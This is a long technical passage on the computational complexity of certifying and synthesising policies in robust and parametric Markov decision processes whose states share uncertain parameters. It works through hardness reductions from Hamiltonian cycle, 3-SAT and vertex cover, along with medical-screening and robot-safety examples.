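Like friction in robotics, some parameters in medical models are shared between states. *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, by Goh, Bayati and colleagues, compares two ways of screening people for colorectal cancer: a yearly stool test and a colonoscopy every ten years. The model has 11 main health states, from normal through small and large polyps to advanced cancer. Tracking surveillance and time intervals brings the total to more than 15,000 states.

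This large model depends on a short list of numbers. Some are disease rates, such as the yearly chance that a small polyp becomes a large one, which the study treats as known. Others describe the accuracy of the tests, which is much less certain. Five estimates of the share of cancers that the stool test detects range from 66% to 89%, and four estimates for large polyps range from 20% to 67%. The same true figure for large polyps applies in every state where a patient with a large polyp takes the test.

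Ignoring such links can make it harder to tell which option is better. Goh and colleagues estimate the discounted life expectancy of a 50-year-old at between 19.142 and 19.153 years with the stool test, and between 19.140 and 19.145 years with colonoscopy. Because the ranges overlap, they do not conclude that either method extends life more. But both programmes use colonoscopy, since doctors follow up a positive stool test with one. Calculating the two ranges separately allows colonoscopy to be accurate in one programme and inaccurate in the other, so part of the overlap may be spurious.

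Statistical estimation also links states. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use one observed history of the process to build a set of kernels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Sutter and Kuhn, 2023) describes the likelihood-based version, which includes every kernel that makes the history likely enough. For long histories, this set approaches an ellipsoid that spans all the states, so a kernel in the set that fits the data badly in one state must fit it better elsewhere.

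This coupling can tighten the bound on a policy's risk. Suppose the risk depends on the sum of 100 unknown probabilities, each estimated independently with a standard error of 0.001. Within the 95% ellipsoid, the sum can differ from its estimate by at most 0.11. Within the smallest box around the ellipsoid, it can differ by up to 1.12, because every probability can take its worst value at once. A smaller box, designed to contain all 100 true values with 95% probability, still allows a difference of 0.35. An engineer who keeps the ellipsoid can certify policies that would fail with either box, if a computer can find the worst kernel inside the ellipsoid.

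### Certification as a search for a cycle

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the arrows of a graph that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its starting point. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard. Goh and colleagues showed that a fast certifier would solve this problem, and Grand-Clément adapted their proof.

Given a graph with n vertices, build a robust MDP as follows:

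- Each vertex is a state with a single action, so there is only one policy.
- The process starts at a chosen vertex s₀ and can move only along the arrows.
- Each visit to s₀ earns a reward of 1, including the one at the start. Other states earn nothing.
- U contains every kernel for which the probabilities of leaving each vertex sum to 1 and the probabilities of entering each vertex also sum to 1. Such kernels are called doubly stochastic.

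Every kernel satisfies the condition on leaving a vertex by definition. The condition on entering a vertex couples the states and adds only n linear equations. It forces the probability flowing into any group of vertices to equal the probability flowing out, so nature cannot lead the process into a part of the graph that has no way back to s₀, as it often could without this condition.

Nature wants the process to return to s₀ as rarely and as late as possible. Let τ be the number of steps until the first return. After each return the process starts afresh, so its total return R satisfies R = 1 + E[γ^τ] · R, which gives

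R = 1 / (1 − E[γ^τ])

Two facts limit how small R can be. The first is Jensen's inequality. Because γ^t is a convex function of t, its average is at least its value at the average time, so E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^E[τ]. The second fact concerns that average time. Under a doubly stochastic kernel, a process that is equally likely to be at any vertex stays equally likely to be at any vertex. If m vertices are reachable from s₀, the process therefore spends a fraction 1/m of its time at s₀ in the long run, and the average return time is m, which is at most n. Together these facts give

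R ≥ 1 / (1 − γⁿ)

for every kernel in U. A Hamiltonian cycle reaches this bound, since nature can send the process around it with certainty and τ is then always n.

The converse takes one more step because the kernel that reaches the bound might be random. Equality in Jensen's inequality requires τ to equal n with probability 1. By Birkhoff's theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which divides the vertices into separate cycles. If any permutation in the average put s₀ on a cycle shorter than n, the process would return to s₀ in fewer than n steps with positive probability. Every permutation in the average must therefore be a single cycle through all n vertices, which is a Hamiltonian cycle.

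A graph with four vertices shows how this works. It has the arrows A→B, B→A, B→C, C→D, D→C and D→A, and the process starts at A. Only B and D have a choice of where to go. Since A receives arrows only from B and D, their probabilities of moving to A must add up to 1. This leaves one free number λ:

- B moves to C with probability λ and back to A with probability 1 − λ.
- D moves to A with probability λ and back to C with probability 1 − λ.

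With λ = 1 the process follows the Hamiltonian cycle A→B→C→D→A, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 2.91. With λ = 0 the graph splits into two 2-cycles, so the process alternates between A and B forever and the return is 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.26. With λ = 1/2 the process comes back to its starting state after two steps half the time, after four steps a quarter of the time, and so on. This takes four steps on average, as with λ = 1, but the return is about 3.13 because coming back early adds more discounted reward than coming back late takes away.

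Removing the arrows B→C and D→A leaves only the two separate 2-cycles. The column sums then force λ = 0 and a return of 5.26. A certifier that checks whether the return always stays above 2.91 must therefore reject the first graph and accept the second. For a large graph, the same check with the threshold 1/(1 − γⁿ) amounts to deciding whether the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle.

This robust MDP has only one policy, so synthesis is the same problem as certification, and the difficulty comes entirely from nature's choice of parameters.

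### How much accuracy is out of reach

The gap looks large with four vertices, but it shrinks exponentially as the graph grows. For a graph with 100 vertices and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is about 1.0000266 if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. If it has no Hamiltonian cycle but has a cycle through s₀ and 97 other vertices, with the remaining two forming a pair, the worst-case return is at most 1.0000328. The two returns differ by at most about six millionths, and every 22 additional vertices reduce the difference by a factor of ten.

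The reduction rules out fast methods that compute the answer to very many digits. In a graph without a Hamiltonian cycle, Birkhoff's theorem implies that every kernel in U gives an early return a probability of at least n^(−2n). Distinguishing such a graph from one with a Hamiltonian cycle takes a number of digits that grows only slightly faster than n, so a method whose running time was polynomial in the number of digits could do it. But an engineer who wants an accident probability to three decimal places does not need that accuracy, and the reduction does not rule out a fast method for this purpose.

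Wiesemann and colleagues proved a stronger result. As Li and colleagues restate it, deciding whether the worst-case value of a stationary policy exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a non-rectangular polytope. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in the input are small. The Hamiltonian-cycle reduction does not show strong NP-hardness for γ = 0.9, because its threshold contains very large numbers. For 100 vertices, the threshold is 10¹⁰⁰/(10¹⁰⁰ − 9¹⁰⁰).

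Li and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the worst-case value to within ε in time polynomial in log(1/ε), which means polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. They add that the best one can hope for is a running time polynomial in 1/ε, in which each additional digit multiplies the time by a constant factor. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2013 paper for the broader statement that computing the robust value is NP-hard "even to approximate".

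A process built from a 3-SAT formula shows how coarse an approximation can still be out of reach. Give each of the formula's n variables an unknown number ξⱼ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Turn each clause into an inequality, so that "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes

ξ₁ + (1 − ξ₂) + ξ₃ ≥ 1

The values of ξ that satisfy all these inequalities form a polytope. Finding a point in it is easy, since setting every ξⱼ to 1/2 always works, but finding one whose entries are all 0 or 1 means solving the formula.

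The process is designed so that nature does best by choosing 0 or 1. It picks a variable j at random and tosses a biased coin twice, with probability ξⱼ of heads each time. An accident happens if the two tosses agree, which has probability

ξⱼ² + (1 − ξⱼ)²

This equals 1 if ξⱼ is 0 or 1 and is smaller otherwise. In the MDP, the first toss takes the process to one of two states, where the second toss happens, so three states share the same ξⱼ. If nature could choose the three probabilities separately, it could cause an accident every time, whatever the formula.

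If the formula has a solution, nature can use it to make an accident certain. If it has none, every permitted ξ has at least one entry between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose instead that all the entries lay outside this range, and round each to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The three terms in each clause's inequality add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more, and therefore above 2/3. Rounding makes that term true, which satisfies the clause. The rounded values would then solve the formula, contradicting the assumption that it has no solution. An entry between 1/3 and 2/3 makes the tosses agree with probability at most 5/9, so the total risk is at most 1 − 4/(9n).

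Repetition widens this gap. Let the process play 11n rounds without discounting, using a new copy of the states for each round but the same ξ throughout. An accident now happens only if the tosses agree in every round. The worst-case risk is still 1 if the formula has a solution. Otherwise it is at most

(1 − 4/(9n))^(11n)

which is below 1% for every n. The model needs only about 33n² states, so a computer can build it quickly from the formula. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always distinguish a policy that is certain to cause an accident under some kernel in U from one whose risk stays below 1% under all of them.

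With a fixed discount factor, the later rounds would contribute almost nothing, but a single round is enough to leave a gap proportional to 1/n. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the model's size and 1/ε could detect that gap and so solve 3-SAT. The running time that Li and colleagues hope for is therefore possible only if it can grow faster than polynomially in some other quantity, such as the number of unknown parameters.

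### Why the worst cases conflict

In the four-vertex example, the worst value of λ depends on where the process starts. From A, the worst value is λ = 1, which sends the process on the longest possible trip before it returns. From D, it is λ = 0, because the process then moves between D and C forever and never reaches A. The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case at B and at D separately, so it uses λ = 1 at B and λ = 0 at D. The resulting kernel sends the process from A to B and then traps it between C and D. This kernel is outside U, since the probabilities of entering C add up to 2 and those of entering A add up to 0.

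| Start | Worst λ | True worst-case return | Robust Bellman equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.91 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2.12 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any vertex, with equal probability | Any | 2.50 | 0.25 |

The last row shows the conflict most clearly. If the process is equally likely to start at any vertex, it stays equally likely to be at any vertex, so it earns an average of 1/4 per step. The discounted total is 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5 for every λ, so the worst case is also 2.5. Averaging the worst cases for the four starting vertices gives only 1.26, which is too low because no single kernel produces all four. The robust Bellman equation gives one tenth of the true value.

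Dynamic programming uses a single value for each state. This works in a rectangular set because one kernel is worst for every starting state. In the four-vertex example, the true worst-case values of B and C come from different kernels, so an equation that combines them assumes a kernel that is not in U.

Policies have the same problem. In Grand-Clément's example, the agent makes one choice and then stops, and an unknown p between 0 and 1 affects what it earns in two states. In the first state, the best action earns 1 − p. In the second, the agent can decline a bet and earn nothing, or accept it and earn 2p − 1. If the agent is certain to start in the second state, it should decline, because the bet could lose 1.

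Now suppose that the agent is equally likely to start in either state. If it always declines, its average return is ½(1 − p), which is 0 when p = 1. But the bet pays most when p = 1, so it works as insurance against a bad outcome in the first state. Accepting it half the time gives

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

whatever p is. An agent that is certain to start in the second state would risk losing ½ with the same policy. The best action there depends on the chance that the agent could have started somewhere else, and no policy is best for every starting distribution.

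Computers can optimise quickly over policies but not over kernels, even though the return depends on both in much the same way. Grand-Clément explains that the difference lies in the sets being searched. The set of policies is rectangular, because an agent can change its action in one state without changing its actions in the others. Ordinary dynamic programming relies on this freedom. Nature has the same freedom when U is rectangular, but loses it when states are coupled. With a rectangular U, finding the worst kernel is therefore an ordinary MDP in which nature is the decision-maker.

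### Which sets are compatible with dynamic programming

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, asked whether any other kind of set avoids these conflicts. They call an uncertainty set compatible with dynamic programming if the solution of a robust Bellman equation always gives the correct robust value of a fixed policy. This condition is strong because it must hold even when rewards depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. They found that, in general, only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are compatible.

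The proof uses a condition called simultaneous solvability. The condition holds if, for every assignment of costs to transitions, at least one kernel in U minimises the expected cost of leaving each state simultaneously. The earlier example with risk p on the left and 1 − p on the right fails this condition, because p = 0 minimises the risk on the left and p = 1 minimises the risk on the right.

Compatibility implies simultaneous solvability, as shown by the case γ = 0, where only the first step's reward matters. Suppose the process starts in each state with equal probability, the policy chooses each action with equal probability, and the rewards are the costs. The robust value is then the lowest average value across states that can be achieved with a single kernel. The Bellman equation gives the average of the lowest values that can be achieved with a separate kernel for each state. The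 two are equal only if one kernel achieves the minimum in every state.

Simultaneous solvability in turn implies that U is rectangular, provided U is closed, bounded and convex. If one kernel can always minimise every state's cost at once, then U and its rectangular hull have the same minimum for every linear cost. U must then equal its hull, because if the hull contained a point outside U, a hyperplane would separate that point from U, and some linear cost would have a lower minimum over the hull than over U.

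The result requires the convex hull of U, the smallest convex set containing it, to be rectangular, but U itself need not be. Grand-Clément gives the example of the four corners of a square together with its centre. These five points are not a product of separate choices, but the centre is never the only minimiser of a linear cost, so including it does not change the worst case. He also proves a matching result about policies. Suppose there are at least two states and two actions, and U is closed, bounded and convex. Then U guarantees a policy that is best for every starting distribution, whatever the rewards and discount factor, only if U is s-rectangular.

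Because the theorem covers every possible reward, it guarantees only that each coupled convex set has some task for which the Bellman equation fails. The equation is still correct for the earlier agent that faces risk p in both states, because p = 1 is the worst case in both.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also study a weaker form of compatibility, in which rewards cannot depend on the next state. They prove that every coupled set that satisfies it, including certain models in which a few independent factors drive many states, has an equivalent rectangular set that gives every policy the same robust value. Such a coupled set may describe the uncertainty more accurately, but using it cannot certify any policy that would fail under the equivalent rectangular set.

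The robust Bellman operator is a contraction whether or not U is rectangular, so value iteration still converges to a single answer, and a user may not notice that U is the wrong kind of set. A later version of *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* notes that this answer is the optimal value for the s-rectangular hull of U. It is a valid but pessimistic guarantee for U itself, and the resulting policy may perform poorly on new data.

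The failure of dynamic programming also does not imply NP-hardness. Grand-Clément and colleagues stress that they do not claim robust MDPs are impossible to solve without it. If U is a short list of kernels, a computer can evaluate the policy under each one. The four-vertex example has infinitely many kernels but only one unknown, λ, and its return is a ratio of two polynomials in λ, which a computer can minimise directly. Dynamic programming fails there even though certification is easy. The hardness proofs need the number of unknowns to grow with the size of the model.

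## Safety probabilities that depend on unknown parameters

Researchers in formal verification, the field that mathematically proves properties of hardware and software, study shared parameters directly. Their basic model is the parametric Markov chain. A Markov chain is an MDP with only one action in each state, and any MDP becomes one when the agent fixes a stationary policy. In a parametric chain, the transition probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters, such as p, 1 − p or p². Assigning a number to each parameter gives an ordinary chain. A parametric MDP also lets the agent choose among actions. Researchers usually ask how likely the process is to reach a target state, here the unsafe one, so there is no discounting.

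In the simplest models, every uncertain transition has probability p or 1 − p for some parameter p, and each parameter can independently take any value from 0 to 1. Transition probabilities at different states can still depend on each other, because several states can share a parameter. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an agent that flips a coin of unknown bias. A model with separate intervals allows the bias to change with the agent's memory state, which they call unrealistic.

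### A worst case between the extremes

Suppose a delivery robot crosses two patches of the same wet floor, and its wheels slip on each patch with unknown probability p. A slip on the first patch turns the robot towards a stairwell. If its wheels then slip on the second patch, it stops before the edge, but if they grip, it drives over. The probability of an accident is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

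| Values checked | Worst risk found |
|---|---|
| Only p = 0 and p = 1 | 0 |
| Every p from 0 to 1 | 1/4 |
| A separate p for each patch | 1 |

An engineer who tests only the extreme values will approve an unsafe robot if the risk limit is 0.1, and one who treats the patches as independent will reject a safe robot if the limit is 0.3.

With separate slip probabilities p₁ and p₂, the risk would be p₁(1 − p₂). This is linear in each probability, so a worst case always occurs at extreme values. The shared parameter forces p₁ = p₂ = p, so the risk becomes p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/2. Testing more values of p would find the peak here, but testing every combination of 11 values for 20 parameters would take about 7 × 10²⁰ runs.

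### Turning polynomials into chains

Parametric chains are hard to certify because they can represent any polynomial. A product such as x²y becomes a sequence of three transitions with probabilities x, x and y, where any other outcome leads to a harmless dead end. A starting state with fixed probabilities can add such products. For ½x² + ⅓y, the process enters the sequence for x² with probability 1/2 and the sequence for y with probability 1/3, and otherwise goes to the dead end.

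Terms with a minus sign take more work, because probabilities cannot be negative. Consider f = y − 2x²y. A process that has to pass tests with probabilities y, x and x can fail at the first, second or third test, so

1 − x²y = (1 − y) + (1 − x)y + (1 − x)xy

Substituting this into f gives

f + 2 = y + 2(1 − y) + 2(1 − x)y + 2(1 − x)xy

The coefficients on the right are positive and add up to 7. Dividing by 8 turns them into probabilities, with 1/8 left over for the dead end. The resulting chain reaches the unsafe state with probability (f + 2)/8, so the risk is at most 1/4 exactly when f ≤ 0. Junges and colleagues, who credit the method to Ventsislav Chonev, show that it works for every polynomial and that a computer can build the chain in polynomial time.

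They use it to prove that deciding whether some parameter values make the risk at least c is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning that the problem is in ∃ℝ and as hard as any other problem there, even for chains without cycles. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of quadratic equations has a common solution. Adding the squares of the equations gives a polynomial of degree 4 that is never negative and equals zero only at a common solution. The proof then translates this polynomial into a chain whose risk can reach c only if a solution exists.

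Bad parameter values give a short proof of danger only if someone can write them down, and fractions are not always enough. In a variant of the robot example, an accident requires slips on two patches, then at most one slip on the next two. The risk is p²(1 − p²), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at p = 1/√2. No fraction equals 1/√2, so no fractional value of p can disprove the claim that the risk is always below 1/4. A square root is still easy to describe, but with many parameters the values can be far more complicated.

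### Strict limits and zero risk

A requirement that the risk be "at most c" fails only if some parameter values push the risk strictly above c. In a chain without cycles, the risk changes continuously with the parameters, so some nearby rational values also push it above c, although writing them down may take an enormous number of digits. For this strict version of the problem, Junges and colleagues proved only NP-hardness. They knew of no proof that deciding whether a single strict polynomial inequality has a solution is ∃ℝ-hard.

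Their NP-hardness proof nevertheless rules out coarse approximations. It translates a 3-SAT formula into a chain that reaches its target with probability 1 for some parameter values if the formula has a solution, and at most 2/3 for all values if it has none. As in the earlier process with repeated coin tosses, the chain uses each parameter twice in a row to penalise values other than 0 and 1. Here, however, no inequalities link the parameters, and reusing them in different states is enough to make the problem hard.

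Engelen and colleagues use the class ∀ℝ, the counterpart of ∃ℝ for sentences with only "for every" quantifiers. Deciding whether a polynomial stays at or below zero throughout a bounded region is ∀ℝ-complete. They build a robust MDP in which one policy's value equals the polynomial and another policy always earns zero, and ask whether the first policy's value ever exceeds the second's. Since the second policy's value is constant, this amounts to checking a bound on the first policy's value under every kernel. Certification over general polytopes is therefore ∀ℝ-complete, which strengthens the earlier NP-hardness result. The same argument should settle the strict version for parametric chains. The 2026 result on exists-forall sentences places both ∃ℝ and ∀ℝ inside the counting hierarchy.

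A requirement of zero risk is much easier to check. Setting every parameter to 1/2 keeps every transition possible, so if any parameter values allow a path to the unsafe state, this setting does too. A single graph search can therefore check the requirement, however many parameters there are. Deciding whether some parameter values make an accident certain is NP-complete, because setting parameters to 0 or 1 can remove the transitions that lead to safety. If every parameter must lie strictly between 0 and 1, this problem can also be solved in polynomial time.

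### When the agent has choices

In a parametric MDP, the failure risk an agent can guarantee depends on whether it may choose its policy after learning the parameters. For example, the actuator from the discussion of regret fails with probability (p − c)² at slip level p and calibration c. The calibrations are 1/8 apart, so an agent that knows p can pick one at most 1/16 away and keep the risk at or below 1/256. If it must commit to a policy without knowing p, the lowest risk it can guarantee is 1/4, with c = 1/2.

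Junges and colleagues study questions in which the parameter values are chosen before the policy. One question is whether some parameter values and some policy together produce a risk above c. If not, every policy is safe under all parameter values, which would help an engineer who does not know what policy a learning agent will end up with. Another is whether some parameter values make every policy dangerous. If not, an agent that knew the parameters could always find a safe policy, though it might need different policies for different values. The table gives the complexity of these questions, which Junges and colleagues established in 2020.

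| Do some parameter values exist for which... | Any number of parameters | Fixed number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| a chain's risk is at least c? | ∃ℝ-complete | in P |
| a chain's risk is above c? | NP-hard, in ∃ℝ | in P |
| some policy's risk is at least c? | ∃ℝ-complete | in NP |
| some policy's risk is above c? | as hard as for chains | in NP |
| every policy's risk is at least c, or above c? | ∃ℝ-complete | in NP |

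Deciding the question for "some policy" is no harder than deciding it for a chain, because extra parameters can represent the agent's choices. Together, these parameters set the probability of each action. This allows policies that randomise, but the answer stays the same because some deterministic policy produces the highest risk for any fixed values of the original parameters.

The "every policy" question is ∃ℝ-complete even for strict limits. To prove this, Junges and colleagues build a chain for each inequality in a list of polynomial inequalities. The agent's only decision is which chain to enter, so every policy is dangerous only if all the inequalities hold for the same parameter values. Deciding whether a list of strict polynomial inequalities has a common solution was already known to be ∃ℝ-complete.

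Synthesis reverses this order, because it asks for one policy that is safe for all parameter values. The results in the table do not determine its exact complexity. If such a policy exists, an agent that knew the parameters could also stay safe, but the actuator example shows that the converse can fail.

### A few parameters and many states

Many realistic models have thousands of states but only a few unknown parameters. For any fixed number of parameters, certifying a chain takes polynomial time. Junges and colleagues credit this result to Lisa Hutschenreiter, Christel Baier and Joachim Klein.

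The question can be written as a sentence about real numbers, with a variable for each state and each parameter. The state variables satisfy linear equations, which a computer can solve while leaving the parameters as symbols. Theresulting formula is a single ratio of polynomials in the parameters. If the number of parameters is fixed, checking a limit on this ratio takes polynomial time. Keeping the state variables in the sentence would be too slow, because the known methods take time exponential in the number of variables.

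Junges and colleagues give the example of a procedure that simulates a six-sided die by flipping two coins in turn. The coins come up heads with probabilities x and y. Solving the equations gives the probability of rolling a two:

x(1 − x)(1 − y) / (1 − xy)

The denominator appears because some sequences of flips return the procedure to an earlier state. With fair coins, the formula gives the expected 1/6. Now suppose this probability must exceed 3/20 whenever x and y both lie between 2/5 and 3/5. The probability falls as y rises, so the worst y is 3/5. With y fixed at 3/5, the probability rises with x throughout the range, so the worst x is 2/5. At these values the probability is 12/95, or about 0.126, so the requirement fails.

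For MDPs with a fixed number of parameters, all the questions in the table are in NP. The short proof is a policy rather than a set of parameter values, which might be irrational. If the question is whether some policy is dangerous, fixing the policy given in the proof turns the MDP into a chain, which the method above can check. If the question is whether every policy is dangerous, the proof is the safest policy for the bad parameter values. The computer then checks that some parameter values make this policy both dangerous and at least as safe as every alternative. Junges and colleagues leave open exactly how hard these problems are, even with a single parameter.

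A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow here, because the exponent grows with the number of parameters. Junges and colleagues report that in practice, general solvers for real arithmetic perform worse than methods such as parameter lifting, which bound the risk in a simplified model and refine that model where necessary.

### Probabilities chosen once or at every visit

An interval Markov chain gives a range for each transition probability, with no parameters shared between states. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*, compare two readings of these ranges. In the first, nature chooses all the probabilities once, before the process starts. In the second, nature chooses again, within the same intervals, each time the process visits a state.

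Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* that the two readings give the same highest and lowest probabilities of reaching an unsafe state. The second reading amounts to an ordinary MDP whose actions are the possible choices of transition probabilities. In such an MDP, some stationary policy is always optimal for reaching a target, so changing the choice between visits to a state cannot raise the highest probability or reduce the lowest.

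The readings can differ when a requirement combines several probabilities. Suppose a process moves to hazard A with probability p and to hazard B with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. The requirement is that at least one hazard has a probability of at most 1/2. If nature chooses once, this holds for every p. Under the second reading, PCTL, the logic Sen and colleagues use to express requirements, compares each probability with its limit separately, in its own worst case. Each hazard then has a worst-case probability of 1, so neither meets its limit and the requirement fails. The two readings would agree if the requirement were that both hazards stay within their limits, because each limit would have to hold in its own worst case under either reading.

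Such combinations make the first reading hard even without shared parameters or cycles. In *Model-Checking ω-Regular Properties of Interval Markov Chains*, Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger encode a logical formula with m variables in a single random step. The process moves to state i with a probability between 1/m³ and 1/m, and variable i counts as true if this probability exceeds 1/(2m). Each choice by nature therefore assigns true or false to every variable. Replacing each variable with its probability condition gives a requirement that holds under every choice exactly when the formula is always true. Checking PCTL requirements under the first reading is therefore both NP-hard and coNP-hard, and the best upper bound in the two papers is PSPACE. For the second reading, Chatterjee and colleagues lowered the upper bound from PSPACE to coNP.

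A single probability can also differ between the readings if it depends on the order of events. Suppose a process keeps returning to a state s, from which it moves left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. An accident happens if the first move is left and the second is right. If nature chooses p once, the risk is p(1 − p), as in the robot example, which is at most 1/4. If nature can choose again at each visit, it can set p = 1 the first time and p = 0 the second, which makes the accident certain.

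To check requirements like this, Chatterjee and colleagues combine the chain with an automaton that tracks the relevant past events. The combined model contains a copy of s for each possible record of the past. If nature chooses only once, all the copies must have the same probabilities, so the interval chain becomes a chain with parameters shared between states. If nature can choose again, the copies are independent. When the requirement limits a single probability, an engineer can therefore soundly substitute the second reading for the first, though this will sometimes reject a safe system.

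### Regret over general polytopes

Parameters shared between states also make regret harder to certify. Certifying one policy's regret is coNP-hard when choices are independent, but Engelen and colleagues prove that it is ∀ℝ-complete for general polytopes. In their construction, the agent chooses between an action worth nothing and an action leading to a chain whose value is a polynomial f of the parameters. The policy under test always takes the worthless action. The best policy for given parameters takes the other action when f is positive, so regret is proportional to f where f is positive and zero elsewhere. The worst-case regret is therefore zero exactly when f is never positive.

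Finding the policy with the lowest worst-case regret is also ∀ℝ-hard. The proof starts with two policies and the hard question of how far the value of one can exceed that of the other. It then builds a new model in which the agent's only real decision is the probability x of following the first policy instead of the second. The worst-case regret is the larger of

(1 − x)D and xE

where E is a fixed positive number and D increases with the largest gap between the two original policies. The best x makes the two expressions equal, which gives a regret of DE/(D + E). If E = 1, for example, the lowest regret is at most 1/2 exactly when D ≤ 1. A fast method for finding the lowest regret would therefore also reveal whether the gap exceeds a given limit.

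The best known upper bound for this problem is ∃∀ℝ, the class of questions that reduce to exists-forall sentences. Engelen and colleagues leave open whether the problem is complete for that class, but they prove completeness for a version in which the agent prepares up to k policies and its regret depends only on the one that does best under the true kernel. For the actuator, preparing the calibrations 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces the worst-case regret from 1/4 to 1/16, provided the agent ends up using the best of the three. The 1/16 figure doesn't include the effort of finding out which one that is.

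## Limits on how many times the model can deviate

Another way to couple states is to limit how many of them can deviate from their expected behavior. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposes a model in which each state has nominal transition probabilities, which are the engineer's best estimates, and a local uncertainty set around them. At most D states may deviate from their nominal probabilities, each to any value in its local set. The overall uncertainty set contains only the nominal kernel when D = 0 and is rectangular when D equals the number of states.

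Limiting the number of deviations suits rare, separate faults. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions, each with an accident risk of 0.1% normally and 10% when its signals have failed. If the signals can fail at all 20 junctions, the worst-case risk is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they can fail at no more than two, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁸ × 0.9², or about 20%. When the signals at each junction fail independently with probability 1%, three or more junctions are affected about once in a thousand cases. With a rectangular set, the engineer must also plan for failures at all 20, which have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰.

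Mannor and colleagues give a formula for choosing the budget D. If states deviate independently and μ is the average number of deviations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of deviations is at most

μ + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18μ/L)), where L = ln(1/δ)

For 1,000 states that each deviate with probability 1%, μ is 10 and the formula gives a 95% limit of 18 deviations, while an exact calculation gives 15. Both figures hold only if the states deviate independently. A power cut that disabled every signal at once would exceed the budget, so the guarantee would not apply.

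### Faults fixed in advance

In the non-adaptive version of the model, nature chooses the deviating states and their new probabilities before the process starts, and the agent never learns which states they are. For any given set of deviating states, the remaining uncertainty is rectangular, so a certifier can try every group of D states and solve a linear program for each. This takes polynomial time for a fixed D, but the exponent grows with D. With 1,000 states, there are 499,500 groups of two and about 7 × 10³² groups of 15.

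Mannor and colleagues proved that synthesis is NP-hard when D is part of the input, even if every local set is a line segment, containing only the mixtures of two distributions. Their proof uses vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of D vertices that touches every edge. This problem is NP-complete even if every vertex has exactly three edges.

For such graphs, a short reduction shows where the difficulty comes from. Given a graph with n vertices, build a robust MDP as follows:

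- Each vertex is a state with a single action, and the process is equally likely to start at any of them.
- At a normal vertex, the process ends safely with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to one of the three neighbours at random.
- At a fully faulty vertex, an accident is certain. The local set is the line segment between the normal distribution and this one.
- At most D vertices can deviate.

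Nothing is worse than a certain accident, so nature always goes to the far end of the segment and only has to decide where to put the D faults. Wherever they are, the process starts at a normal vertex with probability 1 − D/n and then ends at once with probability 1/2. The worst-case risk is therefore at most

1 − ½(1 − D/n) = ½(1 + D/n)

If the faults form a vertex cover, every neighbour of a normal vertex is faulty, so a process that does not end at once has an accident on its next step, and the risk reaches this limit. If some edge has no fault at either end, the process can start at one end, cross to the other and stop there safely. This happens with probability 1/(6n), so the risk is at least that much below the limit.

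Two graphs with six vertices and three possible faults illustrate the difference. In the first graph, three vertices on the left each connect to all three on the right. The left vertices form a cover, so the worst-case risk is 0.75. The second graph consists of two triangles joined by three edges. A cover needs two vertices from each triangle, so three faults are not enough, and the worst-case risk is about 0.717. With a risk limit of 0.73, a certifier must reject the first system and accept the second.

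As in the Hamiltonian-cycle reduction, the agent has only one policy, so certification is as hard as synthesis, and randomisation or memory would not help. The gap here shrinks only in proportion to 1/n rather than exponentially. Unless P = NP, no method can compute the worst-case risk to within a small multiple of 1/n in time polynomial in n.

Synthesis becomes harder still when the agent has real choices but cannot randomise. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) proves that finding a deterministic policy is hard for the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there a short x such that every short y passes a quick test?" Here x is a policy and y is a set of faults. In the proof, the policy determines which of several graphs nature has to cover, so the agent looks for a graph with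 no small cover. Engineers often solve NP-hard problems with integer programs, which are linear programs whose variables must be whole numbers. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no integer program of polynomial size can express the problem of finding a deterministic policy.

Synthesis is also hard when the budget is small. With D = 2, a certifier only needs to check every pair of deviations, but Wu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any stationary deterministic policy has a worst-case reward above zero. Their proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a process that starts on one of two branches with equal probability. On the first branch, the policy picks one literal from each clause to make that clause true. On the second, it picks one literal of each variable to pass through, which should be the false one. If the policy picks the same literal on both branches,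 nature can use one deviation to divert the first branch to that literal's state and the other to make the state fail, so both branches earn nothing. A policy based on a satisfying assignment avoids this conflict and always keeps one branch intact, so its reward is at least 1/2. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best worst-case reward.

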